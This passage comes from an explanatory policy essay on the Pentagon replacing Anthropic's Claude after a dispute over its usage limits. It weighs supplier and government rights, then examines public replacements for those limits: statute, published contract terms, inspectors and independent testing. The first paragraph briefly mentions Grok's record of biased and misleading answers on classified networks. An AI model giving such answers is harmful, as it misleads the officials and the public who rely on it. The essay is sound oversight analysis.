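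The test also applies in reverse, when a government inherits a supplier it distrusts. Grok already runs on classified Pentagon networks, and Rozenshtein argues that a future administration should be able to end that, given the model's record of biased and misleading answers. But if that administration also called xAI a supply chain risk because it disliked the company's contract terms, and barred every defence contractor from using Grok in Pentagon work, people who supported Anthropic's exclusion might object to their opponents using the same power.

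Letting suppliers decide how the state uses their products would allow xAI to block the use of its models in asylum processing. But if officials may punish any company that refuses a lawful use, a future government could punish a refusal that the reader admires. Under a narrower principle that avoids both problems, the government and the supplier may each openly decline a contract or let it end without punishment from the other, and public law determines what the state may do with any supplier's model.

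Under this principle, Anthropic may insist on its two limits and the Pentagon may buy elsewhere. The principle rules out sabotage by the supplier and any penalty beyond the lost business. Both sides also need a practical way to end the arrangement, such as the handover clauses that would have kept Claude running while the Pentagon replaced it. However, where the law permits a harmful use, the principle doesn't protect anyone once a willing supplier takes over.

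By this standard, Anthropic's restrictions were a private promise that may have benefited the public. No public body had written the terms or could enforce them. When the restrictions ended, the state kept all its own power to test or regulate developers. The people the restrictions might have protected may be worse off, and their protection now depends on public rules. For autonomous weapons, the directive sets a weaker limit that the Pentagon can change. For bought data, almost nothing in statute replaces Anthropic's surveillance ban, so the fifth premise is much stronger there.

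### What could replace a supplier's limits

| Replacement | What exists in December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Duties to tell Congress about autonomous weapons and waivers | Limits on use that bind every supplier |
| Published contract terms | OpenAI's excerpts and heavily redacted papers | Full terms on permitted uses |
| Inspectors | The Pentagon's inspector general | A guaranteed record of how officials use each model |
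| Independent testing | A Pentagon test office with half its former staff | Regular tests of each important model |

Publishing the terms on permitted uses would probably be the quickest improvement. A surveillance clause can be published without revealing a target or a military plan, and OpenAI has already published some of its wording. Senator Warren has requested the full terms and received no known answer, but Congress could require the Pentagon to publish these clauses in every contract. That would not prevent breaches, but it would let legislators see which limits disappear when the Pentagon changes suppliers.

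Inspectors can look for breaches that a supplier never sees, and they remain in place when the Pentagon switches models. An incident register would help them with failures that someone reports, but it would miss a surveillance programme that worked as its managers intended. To find such a programme, inspectors would need logs of what officials asked the model to do, and the authority to read them.

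The Senate bill would give the Pentagon's independent test office the job of checking that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. The Commerce Department's testing centre has agreements with the main developers but little money and no permanent leader.

Congress has already ordered the Pentagon to assess the AI models it uses. Under the defence law for 2026, a team must finish a standard assessment method by 1 June 2027 and assess the department's major AI systems by 1 January 2028. The models that replaced Claude could therefore run for more than a year before their first compulsory assessment. These assessments will not be independent, because the team is led by the chief digital and AI officer, whose office awarded the 2025 contracts to the four developers.

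The requirement also excludes systems that the Pentagon uses only for research or testing, and those with fewer than 500 users a year. A targeting or surveillance tool for 400 analysts, for example, would not have to be assessed. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems, with potentially the most serious consequences, might have only a few users.
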